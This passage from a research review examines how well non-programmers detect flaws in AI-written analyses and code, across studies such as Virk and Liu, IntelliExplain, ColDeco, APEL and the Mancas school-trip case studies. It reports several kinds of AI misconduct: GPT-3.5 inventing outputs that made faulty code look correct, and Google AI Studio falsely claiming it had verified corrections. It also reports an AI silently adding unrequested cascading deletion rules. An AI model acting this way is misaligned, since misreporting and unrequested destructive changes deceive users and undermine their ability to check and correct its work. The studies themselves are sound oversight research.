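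| Study | Who judged | What they saw | Warned? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | 10 and 18 non-programmers | Explanations of flawed analyses | Yes | People who named a given flaw | None found consistently in the first survey. A single tested price: 5 of 10, then 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 with two new layouts |
| Zi and colleagues | 32 beginners | Descriptions and code, half of it faulty | Yes | Tasks with all three outputs right | Description 59.3%, code 32.5% |
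| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Functions and assertions, about half incorrect | No warning described | Right verdicts | Correct assertions 73.9%, incorrect 49.0% |
| Pădurean and colleagues | 917 beginners | Code that had failed tests | Yes | Success at the next step | Planted bugs 89.9%, natural bugs 51.2% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | First-year students | AI outputs in their coursework | Prompted to consider checking | Students' own ratings | Five interactions with major errors |

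The results column does not show that Pădurean and colleagues' beginners did better than Kaufman and Murali's programmers, because the beginners knew that their code was wrong, while the programmers had to find that out. Guessing is also more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. It would get about half of the assertions right, so 49.0 percent on the incorrect ones is no better than chance. A person guessing the output of an unfamiliar function would almost never be right three times in a row, so 32.5 percent reflects some real understanding.

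The same answers can produce very different percentages, depending on how they are scored. Zi and colleagues' students scored 32.5 percent on the code and 59.3 percent on the descriptions when they got credit only for making all three predictions correctly. With credit for each correct prediction, their scores rise to about 46 and 81 percent. Virk and Liu's figures are the shares of people who noticed one particular flaw, so they depend on the flaw.

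The most important difference between the studies is what counted as a flaw. Zi and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali, and Pădurean and colleagues used a written description or a set of tests to define the right result, and counted departures from it as flaws. These were mostly implementation flaws. Virk and Liu's participants looked for approach flaws and had no description of the right method to check against. The results for beginners and programmers therefore don't show whether a programming course would help a sales manager notice an approach flaw, such as a forecast that ignores Christmas.

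## Why are flaws missed, and do clearer explanations help?

A programming course would help the sales manager only if she misses flaws because she lacks technical knowledge. A professional might read about a flawed analysis and find nothing wrong for at least four other reasons. Several of these can apply to the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

| Possible reason | What to expect if it is correct |
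|---|---|
| Readers lack technical knowledge | They miss flaws in the statistics but catch those that take only marketing knowledge or careful reading |
| Readers make too little effort | Those who spend longer, or stand to gain more, find more flaws |
| Readers assume the output is right | They seldom object, and a warning makes them object more |
| Paragraphs of prose obscure the AI's decisions | Listing the decisions as separate steps makes flaws in them easier to notice |
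| Readers have no alternative in mind | Showing a better option makes them notice the weakness of the AI's choice |

Missing technical knowledge explains some of the failures. A real estate manager in Virk and Liu's first survey wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing than for training, although a model fitted to very little data usually predicts badly. But most participants also missed that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sales peaks, which takes only marketing knowledge to recognise. Half missed that the AI had tried only a price of $1,000 when the user had asked about prices from $800 to $1,200. A statistics course wouldn't obviously have helped with either flaw.

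Effort is harder to judge because neither survey varied the pay. The time participants spent on a task didn't explain who recognised better alternatives, but time is a crude measure of effort. Some of the beginners in Zi and colleagues' experiment seem to have assumed that the output was right. Virk and Liu's professionals wrote too many criticisms to have trusted the AI blindly, though they may still have expected a particular analysis to be sound.

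Virk and Liu suspected the last two reasons in the table, and built their second survey to test them.

### Steps and alternatives

The second survey had 18 participants, recruited by the same criteria as before. Each judged eight analyses, four set out as numbered steps and four as numbered steps with two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each analysis in each format. The language model that had written the original explanations also produced the steps and alternatives, and Virk and Liu edited them.

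They illustrate the format with the comparison of two sales models that reported a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. In substance, one step reads:

- Step: Judge the models by mean squared error, where lower is better.
- First alternative: Mean absolute error, which leaves out the squaring. It gives a better idea of the typical miss but may penalise large misses less.
- Second alternative: R-squared, the share of the variation that the model explains, from 0 to 100 percent. It is easy to grasp but less informative about the size of the misses.

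The second alternative almost reveals the flaw, because a reader who learns that a scale from 0 to 100 exists has good reason to ask why the AI reported a nine-digit number.

The clearest result was for the untested prices. In the first survey, 5 of 10 participants noticed this flaw. When the response was divided into steps, 8 of 9 did, and when it also included alternatives, 4 of 9 did. Virk and Liu conclude that dividing the response into steps helped people notice a fairly obvious flaw. It did not substantially help them notice any other flaw.

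Even this improvement could be due to chance. If the format had no effect, the probability of a result at least as unlikely as 8 of 9 against 5 of 10 would be about 0.14, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The format also wasn't the only difference between the two surveys, which used different participants and different AI responses. Everyone in the second survey saw steps, with or without alternatives, and 12 of those 18 people noticed the untested prices. Comparing that with 5 of 10 gives a probability of about 0.44.

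The comparison within the second survey, 8 of 9 against 4 of 9, is cleaner because both groups judged the same response. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.13. If the difference is real, adding alternatives made people worse at noticing a flaw they could find just by comparing the answer with the request.

### Did the alternatives help?

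The effect of the alternatives seemed to depend on the task. On tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, participants who saw the alternatives found more flaws than those who saw only steps, by what Virk and Liu call a large margin. On tasks 2, 4 and 8, those who saw only steps found more.

Virk and Liu think the technical alternatives may have overwhelmed readers on tasks 2, 4 and 8, where the actual flaws were simpler. On the other tasks, they think the alternatives may have encouraged readers to think harder in general, because the extra flaws readers found weren't directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu describe this as early evidence.

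A simpler explanation is that one group of participants may have been more careful or more capable. Participants found more flaws with alternatives only on odd-numbered tasks, and more with steps alone only on even-numbered ones. Virk and Liu say they alternated the formats for each participant. If half the participants saw alternatives on the odd-numbered tasks and the other half saw them on the even-numbered ones, then the same nine people found more flaws on all seven tasks.

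Suppose these nine people together find *a* more flaws per task than the other nine, and the alternatives add *e* flaws. On odd-numbered tasks, the stronger group has the alternatives, so:

flaws found with alternatives − flaws found with steps alone = *a* + *e*

On even-numbered tasks, the weaker group has the alternatives, so the difference is *e* − *a*. If *a* is 4 and *e* is 1, the alternatives appear to add five flaws on odd-numbered tasks and remove three on even-numbered ones. The average of 5 and −3 is 1, which is the alternatives' real effect.

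The alternatives may therefore have helped a little on average, as the large margin on the odd-numbered tasks suggests. But the pattern is weak evidence that they suit some tasks better than others. The same problem affects the result for the untested prices, which were part of task 4. If the stronger group saw that task with steps alone, 8 of 9 overstates how well steps work, and 12 of 18 is a fairer estimate.

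The results also give little support to the idea that people miss flaws because they have no alternative in mind. If that were the reason, giving them an alternative should help them notice the weakness it addresses, but in many cases the alternatives had little effect even when they pointed directly to a shortcoming.

Many of the alternatives were too technical for a fair test, though. For the choice of sales model, the options included gradient boosting and support vector regression, two other kinds of prediction model, and a marketer can't tell whether either would be better. An alternative that a marketer could judge would be "Compare the peak weeks with a calendar of public holidays."

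### Unfamiliar setting or low interest?

Virk and Liu conclude that people miss flaws because they struggle to apply their professional knowledge or critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting. This would explain why marketing professionals, who know about Christmas, didn't mention it when reading about correlations between advertising and sales.

To test this, researchers would need to present the same flaw without the technical setting. They could tell one group in ordinary words that sales peaked in certain weeks because of advertising and discounts, and give another group the same claim with a description of the statistics. If most people in the first group asked about Christmas and most in the second did not, the technical setting would be the likely cause. If both groups overlooked Christmas, the more likely cause would be that people find omissions hard to notice in any setting.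 Neither of Virk and Liu's surveys included the plain version, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Low interest could produce the same results. Virk and Liu report that some participants seemed unwilling to study the methods closely and preferred visual summaries they could act on. Two complained that the alternatives were too technical and focused too much on methods. A manager who skims the method out of boredom will overlook the holidays, as will one who reads it closely but doesn't connect the statistics with her experience of the trade.

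Virk and Liu didn't measure interest, so the surveys don't distinguish between these two managers. A later study could ask some participants to judge an analysis of their own company's sales that they would have to defend to their director. If they found many more flaws than people judging an invented company, low interest would seem to be much of the problem, although familiarity with the company would also help them. The distinction matters to designers because a clearer explanation of the method won't help someone who doesn't read it.

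### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Clearer explanations also carry a risk, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues showed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), before chatbots were common. Participants used advice from an AI to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Each kind of task had about 100 participants per condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer.

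Working alone, people were right on 82 percent of the beer reviews and the AI on 84 percent. People were right on 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and on 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. On both the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

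Participants had reasons to be careful. They learned after each answer whether they had been right, and on the review tasks they earned an extra bonus only if they were more accurate than the AI. For the admission test, a researcher had written a short supporting argument for each possible answer, so when the AI was wrong, participants read a competent argument for a wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining two answers instead of one, which resembles Virk and Liu's use of alternatives. If the AI called a review positive, the display also highlighted the words that made it seem negative. In a pilot study with 50 people per condition, this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but in the main study it did not make them significantly more accurate overall.

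The researchers then tried showing the second explanation only when the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. One reason may be that the AI's less confident answers were still usually right. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was less confident about 25 and correct on 18 of them, so anyone who became generally more suspicious of these answers would have rejected more good advice than bad.

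Later studies help distinguish useful explanations from merely persuasive ones. Kaufman and Murali found that incomplete comments made programmers more confident but not more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. An explanation of a sales forecast does not make the forecast easy to check in this way, because it can describe exactly what the AI did without showing that the method suits the purpose.

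### Turning code back into a request

Translating the AI's code back into ordinary language can help non-programmers check it against what they asked for. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper on tools for checking AI output, gives an example in which a user asks for average monthly sales. The system writes code and then describes it as creating a column called "monthly_sales_avg" from "column sales divided by 12". This is right if the sales column holds yearly totals, but a user who knows that the figures are already monthly can see the mistake without reading any code.

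*IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) tested a similar idea with 20 undergraduates. Nineteen had taken an introductory Python course and 18 had no experience with databases, so most were beginners in Python and close to non-programmers in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. They worked on ten requests for Python programs and ten for SQL queries. The researchers chose requests that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had first answered with faulty code.

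Ten students used an ordinary chat with GPT-3.5. The other ten used IntelliExplain, which described each Python program in a short paragraph and turned each SQL query back into a question. For example, one request was to count the left-handed winners who had played in a tennis championship, but the restated question was about left-handed winners whose opponents were *not* left-handed. A reader comparing the two can see that the AI added a condition.

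With IntelliExplain, students' success rate in getting working code rose from 10 to 22 percent for SQL and from 26 to 52 percent for Python. The reported p-values, 0.042 and 0.021, appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and the SQL result would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

To succeed, students had to notice an error and then describe it well enough for the AI to correct it. The figures for each stage suggest that the restated questions mainly helped students describe errors.

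| | SQL, ordinary chat | SQL, IntelliExplain | Python, ordinary chat | Python, IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which students asked for a correction | 52% | 57% | 66% | 97% |
| Corrections that were accurate | 38% | 53% | 42% | 64% |
| Working code at the end | 10% | 22% | 26% | 52% |

All the starting code was faulty, so the first row gives a rough hit rate, but there is no false alarm rate to compare it with. The hit rate hardly changed for SQL and rose sharply for Python. For Python, however, IntelliExplain also ran the code and showed the results beside a list of expected outputs, while students using the ordinary chat had the list but not the results. Seven of the ten students using IntelliExplain looked at the results first and used them to decide whether to read the explanation carefully. The rise for Python may therefore be largely due to the displayed results.

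The restated questions also didn't always reveal the error, however carefully people read them. All ten starting SQL queries came with accurate restatements, but the error was visible in only five of those restatements. For Python, it was visible in seven of ten descriptions. Yan and colleagues found similar shares in 30 further examples of each kind. A short restatement is easy to compare with the request because it leaves out detail, but sometimes the missing detail contains the error.

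Longer explanations weren't a clear improvement. In the ordinary chat, students often asked for line-by-line explanations, which five of the ten found too long or complicated. Others asked GPT-3.5 to show what the code would do with a particular input. It sometimes made up a final result that matched the expected answer, which misled students by making faulty code look correct. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these errors are weak evidence of how often current systems would make them.

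### Showing what the code does to the data

Spreadsheet users may find it easier to check values than sentences. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents ColDeco, a tool for Microsoft Excel that keeps the code hidden but shows intermediate results in "helper columns". If an AI writes a formula to extract people's initials, ColDeco can show the first, middle and last initials in separate columns before the formula joins them. It also groups rows that the formula treats alike and shows one row from each group. If the formula fails for people without a middle name, an empty result appears next to a correct one.

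Twenty-four spreadsheet users each judged four AI-written programs, two of them faulty, with up to seven minutes for each. They could see plain-language descriptions and the grouped rows for all four programs, but had helper columns for only two. Eighteen described themselves as at least moderately experienced programmers, so the study provides little evidence about people who can't program.

Participants judged the sound programs correctly in 43 of 48 cases, but the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. They ran out of time in 16 of the other 28 cases. The faulty programs were also more complicated, so the gap doesn't show that the faults themselves made the task harder.

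Helper columns produced no significant improvement. On one faulty program, 2 of 12 people with helper columns judged it correctly, compared with 7 of 12 without them. The program was supposed to mark television shows as popular if they met either of two conditions, and its mistake was in the last part of the rule. Users had to split the calculation four times to reach the relevant values, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that this overwhelmed them.

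On that program, people with helper columns were also significantly less confident in their answers. Yet participants rated the columns 4.5 out of 5 on average for showing values. They liked the feature without finding more errors, so satisfaction is not a reliable measure of detection. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute the lack of a measurable benefit to the time limit and the complexity of the tasks. That may be right, but people checking an AI's work in an office are also short of time, so the columns may not help them either.

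Virk and Liu nevertheless cite ColDeco, along with a visual editor for programming robots, as evidence that such tools help people diagnose errors. The measured verdicts for ColDeco don't support this. The ColDeco study also couldn't test the value of the descriptions or the grouped rows, since every participant had both.

There is even less direct evidence that diagrams help with business analyses. Virk and Liu's participants asked for graphs, but the study tested only text. Gordon and colleagues recommend informing users "with visuals as well as text", though that advice came from a workshop. Virk and Liu also point out that some methods are hard to draw. A chart can show weekly sales, but a search for the best combination of price, advertising and discounts involves too many quantities for a simple picture.

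### Asking instead of explaining

A more recent experiment suggests another way to draw on what non-experts know. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studied a spreadsheet AI that asks the user questions, then proposes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps before starting work. Twenty-four people who knew how to use formulas did one task with this "Plan Mode" and another with an AI that started work immediately. The tasks were to create a budget or schedule, or to choose a holiday or film from a table of data.

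Participants preferred Plan Mode on nearly every measure of their experience, but the finished workbooks did not differ notably in content. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited the plan directly. Including those who requested changes through the chat, 10 altered the AI's first plan.

Direct questions apparently prompted participants to contribute much more than the plan, a list of steps, did. Participants directly answered 88 of the AI's 99 questions. On average, each person stated 4.1 requirements in answer to questions and only 0.7 after seeing the plan.

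The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions came before the plan and may have drawn out everything people wanted to say. The tasks also had no correct answers, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed errors. Still, the result fits the difficulty Virk and Liu describe. A marketer who doesn't notice that an analysis leaves out holidays could probably easily answer "Which dates usually affect your sales?" If the AI asks that question before the analysis begins, it might prevent the omission.

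## Can non-experts check a program by trying it?

A non-programmer can check what a program does by running it on a case where she knows the answer. For example, a shop owner whose AI has written a discount calculator can enter a $100 order with 10 percent off and see whether the program shows $90. She doesn't need to know code or judge how the program works, as she would to use an explanation or a plan. But she has to bother to check and know what the right answer looks like.

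### What people say they do

In a survey of 162 non-developers, novices and professionals by Fawzy and colleagues, all three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. Their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about quality.

Their answers about checking differed more. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and about 45 percent of the novices said they often do. Non-developers more often reported lower frequencies, and only non-developers answered "never". In a group of 54, 45 percent is about 24 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 32 to 58 percent.

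Fawzy and colleagues suggest that people at every level of experience know the risks, but that the ability to act on them depends on experience. However, on other survey questions, the median respondent in all three groups agreed that they test or review the code carefully and disagreed that they run it without checking it first. The groups differed more clearly in how they handle errors. The median non-developer agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code, while the median professional disagreed. Non-developers may therefore notice many faults that they can't fix.

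The differences between groups disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had coded with AI, how many hours a week they did so, and how much they coded without it. People who coded more without AI checked more often. Training could still matter, because coding without AI is a large part of what separates the groups. Nearly half of the non-developers never do it.

These are all self-reports, and "checking" can mean anything from reading every line to clicking a button. The stakes also differed, since about 69 percent of the professionals used AI-written code for work, compared with 28 percent of the non-developers, who mostly used it for hobbies and personal projects. Rarely checking a program may be sensible when little depends on it, as with one that picks a film to watch.

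An earlier review by the same team, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), is less encouraging. It collected 132 accounts of quality checks from blogs, articles and forums. People skipped the checks in 36 percent of the accounts and tested or edited the code themselves in 29 percent. These are shares of accounts, not of people. The team also left out experienced developers who reviewed the AI's work without skipping any checks, so the 36 percent probably overstates how common skipping is among everyone who codes with AI.

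Outside programming, most people say they are willing to check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes and 24 percent said they rarely or never do. Some of those who rarely or never check said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

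About a quarter of the 890 respondents said they compare the AI's answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. A search can confirm a public fact such as the population of France, but not a figure calculated from a company's own file, such as its average monthly sales. Another 11 percent said they check when something looks suspicious, and Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip checking when an error is hard to spot. Some respondents asked how they were supposed to check. People may overstate how careful they are, but the answers suggest that many would check a program if they had a practical way to do it.

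### Finding an input that exposes the mistake

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system designed to let people who don't know the database query language SQL choose the right query without seeing any code. An AI first writes several candidate queries for the same request. APEL then finds a small input on which the candidates produce different outputs, and the person chooses the output they think is right.

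One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty candidate program listed the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. Even an expert could easily miss this mistake in the code. But suppose the database contains Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The program returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. A person who sees this tiny database can tell that "Alice" should not be in the answer.

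The candidates came from Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model. For each request, Zhong and colleagues had Codex make 4,000 attempts, discarded those that didn't run, and merged those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 most frequent candidates. The more often Codex had written a candidate, the higher its starting probability of being correct.

The choice of input matters a great deal. If no student in the database has a pet, both programs return nothing and the person's answer can't separate them. If the database has thousands of students, the outputs may differ, but nobody can work out the right one by hand. APEL therefore looks for an input that is both informative and simple, in these steps:

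1. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one whose answer should reveal the most about which candidate is correct.
2. It deletes a random 5 percent of the rows. If this makes the database less informative, it tries other deletions, up to 20 in all, and keeps the best.
3. It repeats the deletions and chooses the most informative database it has found with no more than 30 rows.

The system copies most values from real data, sometimes with small changes, because a table that puts the United States in Asia can confuse people even when it distinguishes perfectly between the programs. The databases people saw in the study averaged about eight rows.

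### What one answer is worth

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a candidate because of a single answer. It lowers the candidate's probability instead, using Bayes' theorem:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the candidate is correct

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two candidate programs have starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a person who picks the right output 90 percent of the time chooses the second program's output.

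| Candidate | Probability before | Chance of this answer if it is correct | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The products add up to 0.42, and 0.36/0.42 is about 0.86, so one answer from someone who can't read either program has reversed the AI's preference.

APEL stops asking a person about a request when a candidate's probability passes 0.9, or after three questions. In this example, it would ask again with a different database. If the second answer also favoured the second candidate, that candidate's probability would rise to about 0.98, assuming the person's errors are independent. But someone who has misunderstood the request may make the same mistake twice, and then the second answer is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

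The same arithmetic allows APEL to compare databases before anyone sees them. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two candidates is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of one of them. Entropy is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the example it starts at 0.97 bits. There is a 42 percent chance that the person will choose the second output, which would leave 0.59 bits, and a 58 percent chance that the person will choose the first, which would leave 0.36. The average is 0.46, so the expected information gain is 0.97 − 0.46 = 0.51 bits. For a database on which both programs give the same output, the gain is zero.

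### What 11 students achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no experience with SQL and neither had nor were studying for a computer science degree. Some might have learned a little of another programming language, so they may not all have been strictly non-programmers. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and then answered questions about 240 requests. On average, 2.5 students looked at each request and answered 1.84 questions each, so APEL had an average of between four and five answers per request.

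The students picked the right output 72 percent of the time. APEL combined their answers with the starting probabilities and chose a correct program for 75 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for Codex's first choice.

| Difficulty of the request | Codex's first choice correct | APEL with the students' answers | Original expert annotators | Correct program among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
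| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

APEL can choose only from the candidate programs, so 88 percent was the most it could have achieved. The students' answers closed more than half of the gap between 59 and 88 percent. The answers helped most with hard requests, where Codex often had the right program but ranked it below a wrong one.

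The students' results show that non-programmers can add a lot to an AI's guess, but not that they generally match database experts. The experts, who wrote the queries for a public dataset called SPIDER, score 75 percent because two of the researchers corrected 61 of the 240 queries. The researchers used APEL to find the mistakes, so the corrected answers may favour the students, who also used it, although one of SPIDER's creators endorsed the corrections. The experts also worked without AI suggestions, and on a dataset that favoured short queries. For example, the expert's query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned one name even if two people shared the lowest age.

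People's willingness to object also matters less with APEL than when they judge a single answer. The students saw up to six outputs in random order, with no indication of which one the AI preferred, so they did not have to contradict the AI to choose correctly.

Several of the students' mistakes had nothing to do with code. Some questions involved tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others were ambiguous. For example, students didn't know how to count Kyle's friends when the database contained two Kyles. Better questions could avoid some of these mistakes. The figures for the AI are also out of date. A newer model would probably rank the correct program first more often, so people would have less to correct.

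Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, describe two other tools that help people check a query. DIY splits the query into parts and shows the result of each on a small sample database that the user can edit. SQLucid combines plain-language explanations with visual highlights and lets the user edit the query directly. In a study with 30 participants, people completed 85 percent of tasks correctly with SQLucid and 67 percent with DIY. The study included experts as well as novices, so these averages don't show how well non-programmers would do.

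An experiment by Ipeirotis and Zheng suggests why running a query on the full database is a weaker test. They gave 20 people who knew SQL 12 questions each. The ten who used an AI to write queries got 46 percent right, compared with 64 percent for the ten who wrote their own, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and produced a plausible table. Participants could see the results, but on a full-size database they had no easy way to know what the results should have been. Ipeirotis and Zheng did not test people without SQL training.

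### When nobody can recognise the right output

The sales manager's request was closer to "find the best model for predicting sales". Suppose a system like APEL gave her a small table with eight weeks of sales and showed her that one candidate predicts 5,200 units for the ninth week and another predicts 6,100. She can't say which is right, because nobody can work out the ninth week's sales from eight rows the way anyone can see whether Alice has two pets.

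If she guesses, her answer is as likely to favour the wrong candidate as the right one. The update then multiplies both starting probabilities by 0.5, which gives 0.30 and 0.20, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, so her answer adds no information. Even the real figure for the ninth week wouldn't establish which model is better, because the better one can easily be further off in a single week.

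Parts of her analysis do have outputs she could recognise. She can make up three months with sales of 10, 20 and 30 and check that the program reports a monthly average of 20. If it has divided by 12 instead of three, it will report 5. She can also ask about prices from $800 to $1,200 and count how many prices appear in the result. With small tests like these, she can find many implementation flaws (mistakes in the code itself) and a few approach flaws (mistakes in the method) without an explanation of how the program works.

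A well-chosen input might even reveal that the program leaves out a holiday. The system could show the manager two future weeks with the same advertising and discount, one in mid-October and one just before Christmas, and ask whether the forecasts should be equal. She may not think of Christmas while reading about regression coefficients, but she could hardly miss it here. Zhong and colleagues didn't test questions like this, so we don't know whether they would work.

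APEL would also ask this question only if at least one candidate took holidays into account, because it selects inputs on which the candidates disagree. If all 16 candidates ignored Christmas, they would treat the two weeks alike, so the expected information gain would be zero and the manager would never see the question. The method therefore can't reveal an omission that the AI makes in every attempt, even if the person answering the questions would have recognised it at once.

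People can sometimes find a flaw shared by all the options they are shown. One request in the SPIDER dataset asked which recording company was founded earliest, but the table listed the founding years of orchestras, not companies. The expert's query returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra. One APEL user, who had never used SQL, spotted the problem from the table alone and wrote in a comment box that the data couldn't answer the question. APEL couldn't use the comment, since it could only choose among programs that all gave some answer.

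### A teacher tests her own app

APEL relies on a computer to find revealing inputs. In two case studies, the user had to find them herself. The first, *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), describes an app for managing school trips. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher with no background in software development, wrote most of the request in Romanian. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio, a tool for building apps by prompting, produced the app in about seven minutes. She tested how the app behaved, while he tested the database design, the queries and the backup file.

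Using the app exposed many faults. The request had limited the app to pupils born after 2013, and the app's calendar enforced the limit. But users who typed a birth date could enter any date, even a future one, and the app then failed to update the pupil's age. It also accepted a trip in the year 1 for a class that started in 2025. In two of the results tables, the headings were one column too far left.

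Someone who runs school trips can see that all of this is wrong. The test that revealed it was also quite similar to what APEL does. It used a small input, a pupil with a date of birth in the future, which the app should obviously refuse. Ordinary use might not have produced such an entry for years.

In the second case study, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) sent the faults back to the AI, which replied that it had implemented and verified every correction. When they tested again, the app still accepted impossible birth dates, its new backup files would not open in Microsoft Access, and several reports lacked the subtotals they had asked for. Users can easily check an AI's claim to have fixed a fault by repeating the test that exposed it.

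After further rounds of corrections, the app passed all their tests. Mancas and Mancas report spending more than 56 hours on testing and correcting, with the teacher doing about 80 percent of the work. The computer scientist had built a version in Microsoft Access from the same request in about four hours. The two versions had different features, and his presumably needed testing too, but the figures suggest that thorough checking can take far longer than building, even when the AI does all the repairs.

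Mancas and Mancas say they have proved that non-developers can obtain a bug-free app. Their case studies describe one determined non-developer who, working beside a computer scientist, found many visible faults and had the AI correct most of them. "Bug-free" can only mean free of the bugs that the two noticed. Nobody else checked the app to count the bugs they had missed, so the case studies don't provide a detection rate. The participants also wrote the papers. Most people who ask an AI for an app won't spend a working week testing it.

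### Faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal

The computer scientist found one of the more serious problems in the part he tested. The app could export its database as a file of SQL commands, and that file contained automatic deletion rules that nobody had requested and the AI hadn't mentioned. Under these rules, deleting one county would also delete its towns, their schools, the schools' classes and the records of every trip those classes had taken. Deleting a single row could remove hundreds of others from seven tables.

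A non-programmer could discover a rule like this by deleting a county and then looking for its schools. But she would have to suspect that deleting the county might affect them, and most users have no reason to. The rule does nothing until someone deletes a county, so the app could work normally for years before it destroyed any data.

A simple calculation shows how little ordinary use reveals about rare faults. If a program fails once in every 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing a failure in 50 tries is

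1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. Even if the program failed once in every 17 uses, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that 50 tries would all go well. A tester can improve these odds by choosing unusual inputs on purpose, as the teacher did with birth dates. APEL does so automatically. Two people rarely tie for youngest in a small group, but a system that compares a program that returns one name with a program that returns both will look for exactly such a case.

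Security flaws are harder to find, because attackers try things an ordinary user never would. An app's owner can log in and see her own records without any sign that a stranger can see them too. The 2025 review by Fawzy and colleagues cites accounts of AI-built apps that did not check who their users were or what those users were allowed to do, though it doesn't estimate how common such apps are.

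A non-programmer who has heard of this danger can partly test for it by opening the app on another computer without logging in. That would reveal a missing login page but not, for example, a database that accepts requests from anyone who knows its address. Neither school-trip paper describes testing who could get into the app, which stores children's names and dates of birth.

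## Do flaws become harder to detect as AI systems change?

Many participants in these studies judged work from AI models that are now out of date. A newer system may produce flawed work less often, which helps a user even if she checks no better than before. But the remaining flaws may be harder to see. These changes can offset each other, so a falling error rate doesn't by itself show that a sales manager can rely on the forecasts she has checked.

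### How often is the work flawed?

The agent that turned two top-five rankings into a table of 25 rows made a silent error, meaning it delivered a wrong result without any sign of failure. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues counted such errors across 1,054 data-analysis tasks. They compared DS-STAR, an existing agent that repeatedly checks its own work, with RADAR, which they had built. Silent errors affected 41.8 percent of the results DS-STAR delivered and 28.1 percent of RADAR's. Both systems ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the difference comes from the software around the model.

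These error rates come from three public test sets, not everyday use, and 378 of the 450 tasks on financial data were classed as hard. A manager who asks for average monthly sales from one tidy spreadsheet probably gets a wrong answer less often. But Yan and colleagues, who were auditing their own system, looked for silent errors only in results that had scored zero, so they may have missed some in results that were only partly wrong.

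Using a better model also raises scores. On 104 of the tasks, DS-STAR scored 0.36 out of 1 with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and 0.53 with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. RADAR's score rose from 0.46 to 0.74, close to human experts' 0.77.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured errors in an AI's replies to its user, which are closer to what a non-programmer reads. It examined the full record of a 21,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude wrote over several weeks in response to 678 user instructions. Two AI models checked the factual claims in Claude's replies against the code and the project's history. One found at least one error in 21.6 percent of the replies, and the other in 23.0 percent. A human researcher reviewed 400 of their verdicts and agreed with more than 90 percent in every category.

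Statements of simple fact, such as how many tests had passed, were wrong about 6 percent of the time. Explanations of how the code worked, which non-programmers depend on, were wrong about 10 percent of the time.

The code itself seems to have been more reliable. In 15 of the 105 episodes in which Claude wrote code, its own tests exposed a mistake, but only four of those mistakes were in the program and the rest were in the tests. These figures exclude mistakes that the tests missed, and one project with one user can't show how often Claude errs elsewhere.

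### How many flawed results get through?

What matters to a user is the share of flawed results among those she accepts. It depends on the base rate π (the share of all outputs that are flawed), her hit rate H and her false alarm rate F:

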